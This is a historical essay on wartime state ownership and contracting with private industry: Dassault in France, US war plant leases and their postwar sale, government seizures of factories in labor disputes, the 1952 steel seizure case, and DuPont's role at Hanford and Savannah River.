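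The state returned as a shareholder in 1979, when it acquired about a fifth of Dassault's company. In 1981, under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, it raised its stake to about 46 per cent and gained a majority of the votes. Dassault, then 89, and the managers he had chosen continued to run the business. In 1985, the year before he died, he had the largest personal fortune in France, more than seven billion francs.

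### Cooperation, design and political ties

Potez's career suggests that early cooperation does not explain Dassault's later success. Potez had agreed to nationalization as readily as Dassault, received more than twice as much compensation and held an equivalent post. He returned to making aircraft after the war but had no fighter to compete with Dassault's, and his aircraft business closed in 1967.

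Cooperation brought both men good salaries and control of large factories for about three years. But Amiot and Morane-Saulnier kept their design offices without joining the state companies, so Bloch did not need to cooperate to keep his. His cooperation was early only in a limited sense, because the Popular Front had promised nationalization before it took office, and the government already had the power to take his factories when he reached his agreement.

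The effect of Bloch's political ties is harder to judge. His access to Cot probably improved his terms in 1936, but he kept his post for two years after Cot lost office. Under Vichy, his association with the Popular Front was more likely a danger than a help. After the war he spent many years in parliament, mostly as a supporter of Charles de Gaulle, which must have been useful because the French state was his main customer. His political position is a less convincing explanation for his foreign sales, although those also needed government approval.

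Bloch's ability to design aircraft, and to keep or reassemble a team that could do so, probably mattered most. Cot, the Germans and the postwar governments all wanted it, though they had little else in common. But Junkers had been a gifted designer too, and that had not saved his company. The outcomes differed partly because the German state could do more without its designer's consent than the French state could. The German Air Ministry could use the police to force Junkers to hand over his patents, and several other firms were competing to supply its aircraft. Cot had a limited budget, critics in the Senate and too few engineers of his own, so he had to offer terms that Bloch would accept.

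## American war plants of the Second World War, from state ownership to sale

The French government had bought existing factories, but the United States needed new ones when it began to rearm in 1940. It paid for most of them, kept ownership and let private firms run them. The U.S. Senate's *Outlines of Problems of Conversion from War Production* put the cost of these plants at about $15 billion. Steinmeyer (1969), in *Disposition of Surplus War Property*, cites a conservative estimate that they added a quarter to the country's prewar productive capacity. After the war the government had to find owners for the plants, and the firms that had run them did not always get them.

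### Why firms would not build

By the summer of 1940, large manufacturers had had idle machinery for ten years, and few wanted to spend their own money on munitions plants that might stand empty in peacetime. They also remembered that after the First World War the government had ended contracts abruptly, left unwanted goods on contractors' premises, and paid claims slowly or not at all.

Officials tried several ways to reduce the risk. In May 1940 Jerome Frank, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested that the government buy non-voting or limited-voting shares in companies that had to expand. In June Congress authorized the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency, to buy stock in defense manufacturers or lend to them, according to Henderson's *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946). But a loan left the company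 in debt for a factory it might not need.

Another tax scheme let a company deduct a fifth of the cost of a new plant from its taxable profits each year for five years, instead of spreading the cost over the plant's normal life. On a $10 million plant, it could deduct $2 million a year, but this saved it money only if it made a profit.

The government's defense advisers then proposed the Emergency Plant Facilities contract. A manufacturer would borrow from a bank to build a plant, and the government would reimburse the cost in sixty equal installments. The government disliked paying interest on money that Congress had already appropriated. Manufacturers disliked the contract because bankers counted the loan toward a manufacturer's total debt and might lend it less for ordinary business. Officials eventually approved only $342 million of plant under these contracts, according to *Financing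 Industrial Expansion for War* (White, 1949).

### The Defense Plant Corporation's leases

On 22 August 1940 the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, which meant that manufacturers no longer had to borrow at all. A firm with a military contract planned the factory and supervised its construction. The corporation paid for the factory, owned it and leased it to the firm, often with an option to buy. The rent was usually nominal, since the government would have paid for any higher rent through the price of the goods.

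The first lease, with the car maker Packard, worked somewhat differently. Packard was to equip a factory to make 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month, two-thirds of them for Britain. Britain would pay $16 million for machinery and the corporation would pay $8 million. Packard would pay the corporation $1,500 for each engine delivered to the US government, and could add nothing else to its price for the use of the machines. At full output, the corporation would recover its $8 million in about twenty months.

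Packard could later buy the corporation's machinery, but only if it bought all of it. The price was the original cost plus 4 per cent interest a year, minus either 10 per cent a year for wear or the rent already paid, whichever gave the higher price. With simple interest, the machinery would cost Packard at least $5.6 million after five years, or 70 per cent of what the corporation had paid.

White contrasts this with the First World War, when the War Department often let contractors include the cost of new factories in the price of their goods. The government thus paid for factories that the contractors kept, which White calls a gift or windfall. Under the new leases, a contractor that wanted the factory had to buy it.

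Big business probably did not invent the leases, though it signed them quickly. Steinmeyer thinks the idea was its own, and quotes a journalist who watched executives arrive in Washington that summer to advise the government while looking out for their own companies' interests. White's evidence suggests that the idea came from officials inside the RFC, including Clifford Durr, who became the new corporation's general counsel. The business-led defense advisers at first considered the corporation useful only for plants that manufacturers would not want after the war. White relied partly on interviews with Durr and his colleagues, who had reason to claim the credit, but he also cites their memoranda from 1940.

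Running a state-owned plant gave a firm little security. The Hudson car company built an ordnance plant for the Navy in 1941 and ran it with 10,000 workers. In 1943 the Navy decided to replace Hudson with Westinghouse when the contract expired in October. According to Time's *Business*, one senior Hudson man learned of the decision from a janitor. The Navy's stated reason was that a change of management was in the government's best interests.

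### What the money built

White attributes two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion spent on industrial plant during the war directly to the government. The Army and Navy owned many plants themselves, including the plutonium works at Hanford. The Defense Plant Corporation alone owned 10 to 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity by the end of the war, according to SNAC's *Defense Plant Corporation*.

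About half of the corporation's spending went to aviation. PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?* describes the corporation's largest aircraft project, a $176 million engine plant in Chicago that the car maker Chrysler ran. The plant had 145 acres of floor space and its own steel forge and aluminum foundry.

Aluminum makers had underestimated how much metal the aircraft would need. In 1941 the RFC set aside $250 million for state-owned aluminum plants. Time's *More Aluminum* forecast that these would help raise American capacity to 700,000 tons a year by 1943. Synthetic rubber was almost a new industry. After Japan cut off natural rubber from Malaya, the government spent $700 million on 51 synthetic rubber plants, according to Time. The most expensive steel project was a $200 million works at Geneva, Utah, far enough inland to be safe from a Japanese attack on the coast.

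### The law on surplus property

The U.S. Congress passed the Surplus Property Act on 3 October 1944, when officials expected the war to last longer than it did. The act covered everything from shoelaces to steel mills. It listed twenty objectives, and obtaining fair value for the government came last. The others included strengthening small business, discouraging monopoly, helping veterans and maintaining employment.

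These aims often conflicted. The buyer who could pay the most for a steel mill was usually a large steel company, and a small competitor might need a public loan to run it. Before the government could sell a plant for $1 million or more, the act required the Attorney General to advise whether the sale would violate the antitrust laws.

Some New Deal planners wanted the government to keep the factories as a guarantee of full employment, but Steinmeyer thinks even they never seriously expected that to happen. Several agencies in turn were responsible for selling the factories before the War Assets Administration took over in 1946. Many of the factories were in remote places or suited only to war work, and the agency generally sold large plants for between a third and a half of their original cost.

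### Alcoa loses its monopoly in aluminum

Before the war, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American producer of new aluminum. The Justice Department had sued it over this monopoly, and the trial began in 1938. When the government needed more aluminum in 1941, it had few alternatives to Alcoa, which had the engineers and the patents. Reynolds Metals, a foil maker that began producing aluminum that year with RFC loans, was much smaller. Alcoa agreed to design, build and run most of the government's aluminum plants. Refusing would have been awkward for a company accused of monopolizing aluminum, and the leases let it use new plants without paying to build them.

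In 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had monopolized the aluminum industry, but postponed a decision on breaking it up until the government had disposed of the war plants. Alcoa was still running seven of them, which had cost $250 million, under leases that expired in 1947 and 1948. The RFC offered to let it stay if it agreed to leave any plant at sixty days' notice. Alcoa refused, so the RFC canceled the leases effective 31 October, Time reported.

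Finding another operator was harder. Stuart Symington, who was in charge of surplus property, wanted Reynolds to take over a works at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, that made alumina, the white powder that smelters turn into aluminum. Alcoa held the patents on the process the works used for low-grade ore, and Time reported Symington's complaint that Alcoa had blocked the deal by refusing to license them. According to Time, he was worried enough about finding competitors to propose leases under which the RFC would bear most of the losses. Alcoa gave way on the patents in early 1946, and Reynolds got the plant.

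Henry Kaiser, who had built ships on the West Coast during the war, had little experience with aluminum. According to the Wilmington Morning Star's *Kaiser Acquires Aluminum Plants* (1946), the government leased him two large plants in February 1946, turning down bids from Reynolds that might have brought in more money, because it wanted another competitor in the industry. Kaiser and Reynolds received all eleven aluminum leases that Steinmeyer records for that year. Kaiser's company later bought three plants outright for $36 million, compared with an original cost of $90 million, according to Time's *Aluminum*. With those plants Kaiser could process ore, smelt it and roll the metal.

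By 1950 Alcoa had lost its monopoly and had about half the country's capacity to make new aluminum. A judge declined to break up the company but required its main shareholders to sell their shares in either Alcoa or its former Canadian subsidiary. Under supply programs that ran to 1955, Kaiser owed the government slightly more metal than Alcoa did. Alcoa was still the largest American producer in the 1960s, in a much larger market.

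Alcoa's cooperation did not cause this loss, since the antitrust case predated the war plants and the RFC was already lending to Reynolds. But cooperation did not protect Alcoa either. Once the plants were built and others could run them, the government needed Alcoa much less, as Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain would predict. Alcoa could still withhold only its patents, and not for long while a court was deciding whether to break up the company.

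### US Steel buys Geneva

US Steel had designed, built and operated the Geneva works for the government. In 1945 it announced that it would neither lease nor buy the plant and would expand its Californian subsidiary instead. That left two possible tenants, Colorado Fuel and Iron and a group led by Kaiser. Time's *Steel* noted that neither had made a specific offer. The Attorney General, Francis Biddle, had advised that selling to US Steel would be improper.

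US Steel then changed its mind. When the War Assets Administration invited bids for 1 May 1946, the company offered $40 million for the plant and $7.5 million for its inventory, and promised to spend $18.6 million on converting it to peacetime products. Steinmeyer describes the competing bids in detail:

| Bidder | Offer | The agency's objection |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel | $47.5 million, including inventory | None |
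| Assets Reconstruction | $38.75 million, plus $75 million of improvements | No proof that it had the money |
| Colorado Fuel and Iron | Rent of $1.5 million a year, after the government spent $47.9 million on the plant | Rent too low to cover the government's new spending |
| Pacific-American Steel and Iron | A fifth of the cost over twenty years, with a $25 million government loan | No proof that it had the money |
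| Riley Steel | $135 million in yearly payments, with a loan of $28.8 million | No source for the loan |
| Judson Warshaw | $132 million, half of it at once | He would first have to sell shares to the public |

Tom Clark, who had replaced Biddle, approved the sale in late May. He argued that US Steel would have only 39 per cent of western steel capacity, too little for a monopoly, and that its share of national capacity would be no higher than before the war. Steinmeyer points out that Clark's letter did not mention three Pennsylvania plants that another US Steel subsidiary was buying at the same time. In a report Clark received on 1 April, his own antitrust staff had concluded that selling Geneva to US Steel was inconsistent with the Surplus Property Act. The report became public almost a year later.

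In June, Colorado Fuel and Iron, which was backed by Rockefeller money, offered to match US Steel's terms if it could pay $38 million of the price through a thirty-year mortgage. Steinmeyer found no sign in the agency's files that anyone considered the offer or even replied.

US Steel paid about a fifth of what the plant had cost, not counting the inventory. But the original cost is a poor measure of the plant's value, because wartime construction was hurried and expensive. The agency's records put the cost of rebuilding Geneva in 1946 at $134 million, or about $103 million after allowing for wear. The Utah Education Network's *Geneva Steel Plant* gives a value of more than $144 million. US Steel paid well under half of each of these estimates.

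The price was low because the government had only weak alternatives to selling to US Steel. Its contract with the company to keep the works on standby would end on 12 July, and a steel mill deteriorates if left cold. None of the other bidders had offered enough cash to take it over. US Steel could withdraw and expand in California, as it had already said it would. A serious reply to Colorado Fuel and Iron might have raised the price, or at least served the act's aim of encouraging competition. Time's *Big Steel Buys a Plum* concluded that the administration had settled the question "in favor of bigness."

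US Steel benefited from cooperating early. It knew the Geneva plant better than any competitor and bought it cheaply. Geneva was the largest integrated steel operation in the West during the 1940s and 1950s, according to Deseret News' *Betcha Didn't Know*, and US Steel kept it until the 1980s.

The government had even less choice of buyer for the Pennsylvania plants. They were extensions of US Steel's works at Homestead, Duquesne and Braddock, built there early in the war because that was the fastest way to get more steel, and nobody else could operate them separately. US Steel nevertheless paid $65 million, which the agency considered their full fair value, according to Time's *Big Steel Buys Again*. That was more than half of what the plants had cost, a much larger share than the government recovered at Geneva. Their location near eastern customers made them worth more, so a buyer with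 no competitors did not always get the biggest discount.

### The rubber plants

The government kept its main synthetic rubber plants for almost ten years after the war, in case it lost access to natural rubber again. In 1952 the plants still made nearly two-thirds of the rubber Americans used. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a plan to sell them. Time's *Rubber* reported an asking price of $350 million for 28 plants, about $200 million less than they had cost.

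Congress made separate rules for these sales. Under U.S. Code's *Section 1941p*, a buyer had to be technically competent but did not need experience making rubber. The sales had to create a competitive industry and give small firms a fair chance to buy its products. The contracts also kept some state control through a national-security clause, which The American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 10678* later put a federal agency in charge of administering.

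By early 1955 the government had sold the six largest plants and had contracts ready for twenty more. Only one small plant, in West Virginia, had attracted no bids. Goodrich-Gulf Chemicals and Texas-U.S. Chemical, both joint ventures between tire makers and oil companies, together bought a plant at Port Neches, Texas, with a capacity of 197,000 tons a year, according to Time.

Time put the original cost of 27 plants at $500 million and their book value, after depreciation, at $160 million. A buyer who paid only half the original cost would therefore still have paid $90 million more than book value. Even so, the long delay probably helped the government, because by 1955 it was selling profitable plants in an established industry, whereas in 1946 it had been trying to sell hundreds of war factories at once.

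### Were the sales a gift to big business?

In December 1946 the *New York Times* reported that a secret study for a congressional committee had found that the 250 largest corporations received 70 per cent of the plants disposed of by the end of June, including all eighteen that cost more than $5 million. According to War Assets Administration figures for the same period, big business received 61 per cent of the plants that cost more than $5 million and only 1 per cent of those that cost less than $100,000. Three days later a *Times* editorial accepted the agency's figures and called the fear of a corporate takeover "childish nonsense."

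The two sets of figures cannot both be right about the largest plants unless they are based on different definitions of big business. The agency's numbers are also somewhat doubtful, because its four quarterly reports for 1946 gave different totals for sales made before that year, and a congressional committee later found that its New York office had counted unverified orders as sales. Steinmeyer concludes that by the end of 1946 the disposals had at best kept the largest corporations' share of production at its prewar level.

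Prices varied widely even among firms that bought the plants they had run:

| Buyer | Plant | Cost | Price | Price as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | Magnesium, Texas | $30.4 million | $20.1 million | 66 per cent |
| Wright Aeronautical | Woodbridge | $32.2 million | $13.0 million | 40 per cent |
| Republic Steel | South Chicago | $91.1 million | $35.0 million | 38 per cent |
| Douglas Aircraft | Long Beach | $11.6 million | $3.7 million | 32 per cent |

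Republic paid only $5 million of its price in cash, according to Time. Kaiser, who had not run his aluminum plants during the war, paid 40 per cent of their cost, about the same share as Wright and Republic. The discount therefore came mainly from the weak market for war plants, not from a wish to reward their operators. A firm with an option like Packard's would often have done better to let it lapse and wait for the surplus sale.

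The operators' main advantage was that few other firms could bid. An operator already had trained workers at the plant and often owned the factory next door. How officials placed the plants in 1940 and 1941 therefore largely determined who could buy them five years later. An essay in American Affairs blames Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, for negotiating major deals personally and letting established companies stifle competition. The criticism is fair in general, although Jones's agency also lent Reynolds the money to challenge Alcoa.

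In *Destructive Creation*, the historian Mark Wilson finds that business leaders resented government control during the war and campaigned against it. He rejects the idea that the war economy was a "military-corporate alliance." According to UNC Charlotte's summary of his argument, *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II*, companies advertised their own part in war production and dismissed the public sector's. That campaign may have mattered more than any single discount, because voters who believed private enterprise had built the arsenal had little reason to ask why the government should sell it cheaply.

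### Three firms that defied the labor boards

The government also seized factories it did not own. WestExec, a consulting firm, counts more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes during the war. In most of them workers had gone on strike, but in some the employer had refused a government order. Those employers were willing to make what the government wanted but objected to its terms for dealing with unions. *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (Ohly 1999) is the Army's own history of these operations.

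Air Associates made aircraft parts at Bendix, New Jersey, and had $5 million in War Department contracts in 1941. Its workers voted narrowly for a union in July. When the union struck on 30 September, the company's president, F. Leroy Hill, hired replacements. The National Defense Mediation Board told him to give the strikers their jobs back at once, even if he had to dismiss the new workers. Hill offered to rehire the strikers within thirty days. The board asked the company's directors to overrule him, but they refused.

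On 30 October President Franklin Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8928* authorized the Secretary of War to take the plant (Roosevelt 1941). Time reported that about 2,100 soldiers moved in, and that the Army required the directors to dismiss Hill and a vice-president before it would return the plant. The directors agreed this time, and the shareholders got their factory back around the end of the year, after two months, under managers acceptable to the Army.

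*A Tale of Infamy* (Baird 1992) argues that the seizure had nothing to do with defense, because output had reached record levels with the replacement workers. Baird is a committed critic of unions and got many of his documents from Hill's widow. But even he describes 2,000 pickets closing the roads to the plant a week before the seizure. Production had stopped or was about to, and the government chose to remove Hill instead of the pickets.

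After the attack on Pearl Harbor, employers and unions agreed to avoid strikes and lockouts during the war and let a new National War Labor Board settle disputes, according to an appeals court opinion on vLex. The S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston, a woodworking machinery maker that had turned to making artillery shells, had about a thousand unionized workers. In August 1942 its president, Harry Dodge, rejected the board's order on union membership, saying he was defending democracy.

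Military police surrounded the factory on the evening of 19 August. The night shift kept working, according to HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*, which draws on Ohly. The Army took the woodworking and electric motor departments along with the shell plant, a step the company called punitive. Dodge lost his job within three days. In October the Army announced that it would withdraw its troops, but this alone did not return the factory to its owners. The company survived and was still patenting woodworking machines in 1955.

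Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, was far larger and made almost nothing for the war. The War Labor Board ordered it to include a union security clause in its contract with 6,800 workers. Members would have fifteen days to leave the union, after which they would have to stay until the contract expired. Sewell Avery, who ran the company, considered this a closed shop in disguise and denied that Congress had given the board the power to impose it, according to Time's *Business*.

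Roosevelt ordered the seizure of Montgomery Ward's Chicago headquarters in April 1944, and two days later soldiers carried Avery out of the building. The government withdrew after about two weeks. In May it also took over a company factory in Springfield, Illinois. In December Roosevelt seized company properties in several cities. He accused Avery of a "bitter fight" against the unions in a statement published by The American Presidency Project. A district judge ruled this last seizure illegal, but an appeals court reversed him. The government returned the properties in October 1945, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

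Avery kept his position until 1955. His decision to hoard cash after the war, while the competing retailer Sears opened new stores, cost his shareholders more than the Army had. Hill and Dodge had lost their posts because of personal defiance, but they ran small firms that depended on military orders. Avery's company could do without government orders, and his directors had no reason to remove him.

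The owners' right to payment was unclear at the time. The Supreme Court settled part of the question in 1951, in a case about a coal mine the government had seized in 1943 to prevent a strike. The Court held that the seizure was a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation, even though the mine's managers had continued to run it. The owner, Pewee Coal, recovered about $2,200 for losses caused by the government's decisions. Under this rule, an owner whose business kept earning money during a seizure might have little to claim, and a dismissed company president had no remedy.

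### The steel companies' victory in 1952

President Harry Truman faced a similar dispute during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union accepted a wage increase that a federal board had recommended, but the companies would not pay it unless the government let them raise prices further. On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike was due, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed in charge as the government's managers, much as AT&T's executives had in 1918.

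The companies obeyed the order under protest and went to court at once. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in labor disputes. Truman's position as commander in chief also did not allow him to take private property to keep production going at home.

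Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. He placed the steel seizure in the last group. The government's lawyers reminded the Court that Jackson, as Attorney General, had defended Roosevelt's June 1941 seizure of an aircraft factory. Jackson replied that the cases differed, partly because the aircraft factory was working under direct government contracts and contained government property.

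Truman returned the mills immediately, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. The companies then agreed to a wage increase and got a price rise of $5.20 a ton. They won much of what they wanted by resisting, but the government could not replace their industry, and they had the time and money to sue.

The ruling forbids a president to seize private plants on his own authority when Congress has chosen other ways of dealing with the problem. Congress could still authorize seizures, as it did for war plants in 1943, provided that the owners received compensation. The ruling also leaves intact the powers that Congress has already given presidents, such as the authority to put military orders first under the Defense Production Act. Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* describes the act's original terms. The ruling does not protect a firm like Hudson, which ran a government-owned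 plant and could lose it when the contract expired.

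## DuPont and the plutonium works

In the autumn of 1942 the US Army asked DuPont, a Delaware chemical company, to build and run a plant for making plutonium, which scientists had so far produced only in millionths of a gram. DuPont agreed for a fee of one dollar, left in 1946 against the government's wishes, and returned to atomic work in 1950 on its own conditions. It had bargained much harder over a powder factory in 1917, and the trouble this later caused explains many of the terms it wanted for plutonium.

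### Old Hickory and the "merchants of death"

In 1917 DuPont controlled, by its own account, about 90 per cent of US capacity to make smokeless powder, the propellant in shells and cartridges. It had built large plants to supply the Allies. Financial History (2017) describes a contract in which France agreed to pay more than twice what the US government had been paying, half of it in advance.

That autumn the War Department decided it needed a huge new powder plant. *Munitions Industry* (1936), the report of the Senate's Nye Committee on arms makers, describes the talks with DuPont. The report is hostile to DuPont and gives little of the company's side, though it quotes from company letters. The government offered to pay all expenses, advance $1 million toward the company's profit and let arbitrators decide the rest. Pierre du Pont, the company's president and one of its ten largest stockholders,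 advised the board to refuse, and it did. He wrote that the directors could not let patriotism "interfere with our duties as trustees" for the stockholders.

The War Department threatened to build the plant without DuPont and appointed a man who apparently had no experience making powder. DuPont would not help him. General William Crozier, the Army's head of ordnance, concluded that only DuPont could act quickly enough, whatever the price. After a three-month delay, the two sides signed a contract for a plant at Old Hickory, near Nashville.

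The government did build another powder plant, at Nitro, without DuPont. According to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *January 17, 1918*, DuPont had picked the site but withdrew after political objections to giving one company so large a contract. The War Department hired a New York engineering firm in January 1918, and the plant was still unfinished when the war ended in November. Old Hickory was running within five months of breaking ground on 8 March, according to DuPont's *Old Hickory*, so Crozier seems to have been right about speed.

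The War Department spent about $83 million building Old Hickory, and DuPont received $1 for the construction, according to the Tennessee Virtual Archive. DuPont made its profit from running the plant, earning $1,961,560 in a few weeks of operation. The Nye Committee estimated that it would have made about $15 million a year if the war had continued. The contract also protected the company from all loss by accident, fire, flood or explosion. It is hard to say how much DuPont gained by refusing the first offer, because nobody knows what the arbitrators would have awarded.

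In 1934 Pierre du Pont and his brothers Irénée and Lammot had to defend the Old Hickory contract at the Nye Committee's public hearings, as Hagley's *Nye Committee munitions investigations photographs* recounts, and critics called DuPont and other arms makers "merchants of death." The committee found large profits but little evidence that the industry had conspired to bring the country into the war, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. It still considered a government monopoly of munitions, and all its members wanted at least strict regulation. DuPont's executives therefore had both business and personal reasons to avoid a second scandal.

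### Groves's request

Plutonium is made from uranium in a reactor, then called a pile. Neutrons from the uranium pass through graphite, which slows them enough for other uranium atoms to absorb them. Some of that uranium turns into plutonium, and the process releases heat, radiation and enough new neutrons to sustain the reaction. Chemists then have to separate the plutonium from the intensely radioactive uranium.

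In August 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed plutonium research at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, suggested that DuPont help with a pilot separation plant. DuPont lent the laboratory some chemical engineers and signed a small design contract on 3 October, without knowing what the plant was for. This account comes from a statement that DuPont and the government drew up a year later, reproduced in the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*.

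General Leslie Groves, who had taken charge of the atomic bomb program in September, wanted DuPont to do far more. At a meeting on 31 October, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, he asked the company to design, build and run the full-scale piles and separation plants. He said that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on DuPont's answer.

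DuPont sent some of its best engineers to Chicago to review the research. On 10 November its executives told Groves and Compton that they had found no positive assurance of success. They said regular production might begin in 1945 if every assumption turned out favorably, but the odds were poor. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes a later interview in which Walter Carpenter, the company's president, compared the job to building a perpetual motion machine. He also feared an accident that might devastate the whole area.

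The company then suggested that the government compare plutonium production with two other ways of making bomb material. A committee of five, including three DuPont employees, spent six days on the comparison. Johnston (2011), in *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible*, found that DuPont's engineers had more short-term confidence in a University of California method of separating uranium. If the government insisted on plutonium, they preferred a pile that used heavy water instead of graphite. DuPont's reluctance was probably genuine, since a company seeking the contract would hardly have given this advice.

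On 2 December Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont chemical engineer who had managed the development of nylon, watched the physicist Enrico Fermi start the first chain reaction in Chicago. Johnston thinks the demonstration encouraged DuPont's executive committee to accept. But Greenewalt later said he had not considered it critical, and Groves had already sent the company a letter of intent the day before. Groves's appeal in President Franklin Roosevelt's name was probably more important. He had assured Carpenter that Roosevelt thought the project was of the utmost importance to the war, and Greenewalt recalled that taking part was a "patriotic duty" after that. DuPont signed on 21 December.

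There is no sign that Groves threatened to compel the company. This makes DuPont a clearer case of early cooperation than AT&T, whose president offered his help only after the government had proclaimed possession of its lines. DuPont had plenty of other war work and few engineers to spare, while Groves had no other contractor he trusted with the job. DuPont could probably have had a large fee if it had wanted one.

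### The terms of the Hanford contract

A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract for a works at Hanford, in Washington State, replaced the letter DuPont had signed in December. According to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, Roosevelt had approved the arrangements by March 1943. For secrecy, the contract omitted the product, process and site or referred to them in code, and a separate top-secret letter explained the terms.

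The government paid all the costs, including the salaries of the DuPont staff who worked on the project.

DuPont's fee was one dollar, and the company had to return any profit beyond that. Its leaders wanted no profit because they feared another charge of war profiteering. Groves explained in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, that the dollar was included for purely legal reasons. The government paid it soon after Japan's surrender. Auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. But TIME reported in 1950 that DuPont had received its dollar only the month before, perhaps because final settlement had to wait until the contract closed.

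All patent rights from the project went to the government. This was potentially a larger sacrifice than the fee, because DuPont could not charge other companies for using what it invented at Hanford.

In return, the government indemnified DuPont against any losses or liabilities. The 1943 memorandum shows why the company insisted on this. The works was to produce about a pound of plutonium a day, when the world had so far produced only four-millionths of a pound. Each of the three piles would need 30,000 gallons of cooling water a minute, flowing through about 1,500 narrow aluminum tubes. If as few as 15 of the most critically placed tubes failed, the pile might stop working, and radiation could keep repair crews out for months. If the operators lost control of a pile, people nearby would be in danger. The memorandum recorded these risks before the plant was running, which would have helped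 DuPont if something had gone wrong.

Carpenter said that DuPont did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war. This gave the government nearly three years' notice that it would need another operator.

Most of these terms had been used before at Old Hickory, where DuPont took a dollar for building the plant and the government covered its costs and losses. The main difference in 1942 was that DuPont also gave up the profit from running the plutonium plant, because that kind of profit had caused it so much trouble in the 1930s.

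### Control over the Chicago scientists

DuPont asked for complete control of the project instead. Unlike most American chemical companies, it designed, built and often ran its own plants, and its managers did not think they could make a half-finished university design work. The indemnity would cover the cost of a disaster but could not protect the company's reputation or its workers. If DuPont was going to take the blame for a failure, it wanted to make the decisions. Groves and Compton gladly agreed, since this spared them from coordinating a company and a university.

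Many of the Chicago physicists had expected to direct the design themselves, with engineers working under them. But DuPont's engineers thought some of their plans were naive. The physicists planned for the pilot pile to run for about a month, cool for a week or two and then be dismantled by remote control, using a circular saw to cut its copper jacket and a crane with suction cups to lift out the graphite blocks. Two senior DuPont engineers doubted that anyone could build the planned production pile.

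Groves wanted Greenewalt to become Compton's assistant, but Greenewalt chose to stay with DuPont and act as its link with the laboratory. He wrote privately that the company had to "infiltrate pile design" even though it was not very welcome. Within weeks DuPont had redesigned the pilot pile to use air cooling. Greenewalt also had it moved from a forest near Chicago to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because he feared an accident or sabotage near a large city. The group planning the pile threatened to resign, as did the physicists Eugene Wigner and Leo Szilard. Wigner argued that DuPont was too diversified to do the job well.

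Status was also in dispute. In 1944 the laboratory's director, Samuel Allison, told DuPont that few of his physicists would become its employees at Hanford. They considered the process a great achievement of physics and did not want to develop it as subordinates in a chemical company. They also feared for their academic careers. Allison suggested lending them to DuPont instead.

Wigner's group proved right about water, which it had suggested as one possible coolant. DuPont's engineers had disliked it because of corrosion, but the Hanford piles used it. DuPont's caution, however, saved the first pile when it lost power within hours of starting up in the autumn of 1944. Physicists traced the problem to xenon, a by-product that absorbed the neutrons needed to sustain the reaction. DuPont had built the pile with room for extra uranium. The finished version had 2,004 tubes, about 500 more than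 the memorandum describes, and loading the extra tubes kept the reaction going. Hanford went on to produce the plutonium for the first atomic test and for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

### Leaving Hanford

DuPont considered staying in atomic energy. In 1943 Greenewalt had imagined piles powering the company's chemical plants. But when he listed the arguments for and against doing atomic research after the war, in July 1944, the case against was stronger. The field was scientifically important, and publishing in it might help recruitment. However, DuPont would struggle to find physicists, and he could foresee no commercial use except perhaps in luminous or sterilizing paints. Any patents would probably expire before they earned money. Nylon and other synthetic materials looked far more profitable.

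The piles were also deteriorating. Neutrons were making the graphite swell, which bent the channels that held the uranium. In August 1945 Hood Worthington, the DuPont engineer in charge of the piles, warned that the graphite was conducting heat less well and might become brittle. The only cure he knew of was to rebuild the piles.

In September 1945, the month Japan formally surrendered, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement. It promised to stay until 31 October 1946 but no longer. Groves thought this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint." Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, pleaded with Carpenter, who politely declined. General Electric took over the works in 1946.

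DuPont could leave easily because it had never asked for anything that would tie it to the project. It owned no part of the works and had no patents to protect there. The government also needed the company less than it had in 1942, since the plant was running and another large firm was willing to operate it. There is no evidence that officials punished DuPont for leaving. In late 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb plants, asked the company to review the chemical processes used in making plutonium.

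### Savannah River

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission wanted more plutonium, as well as material for a hydrogen bomb. In May 1950 it asked Greenewalt, who was now DuPont's president, to consider building new reactors. He said the company would build them only if it had full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first period of operation. He also wanted a letter from President Harry Truman confirming that the project was important to national security. The government made its formal request on 12 June, thirteen days before the Korean War began, although Hagley's guide to the company's papers attributes DuPont's return to that war.

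DuPont made Truman's letter a condition of taking the work. In 1942 Groves had invoked Roosevelt's name in a secret project, but this time the company wanted something in writing to cite if critics accused it of seeking the job. Greenewalt soon used the assurances with DuPont's 122,000 stockholders. TIME reported that he told them the company had not wanted the job and had accepted only because the highest officials called it vital.

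DuPont worked on the same financial terms as at Hanford, turning over its patents and taking a token fee. The American Institute of Physics' *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Company Atomic Energy Division records* gives the fee as one dollar a year, which would have totaled less than $40 by the time DuPont left.

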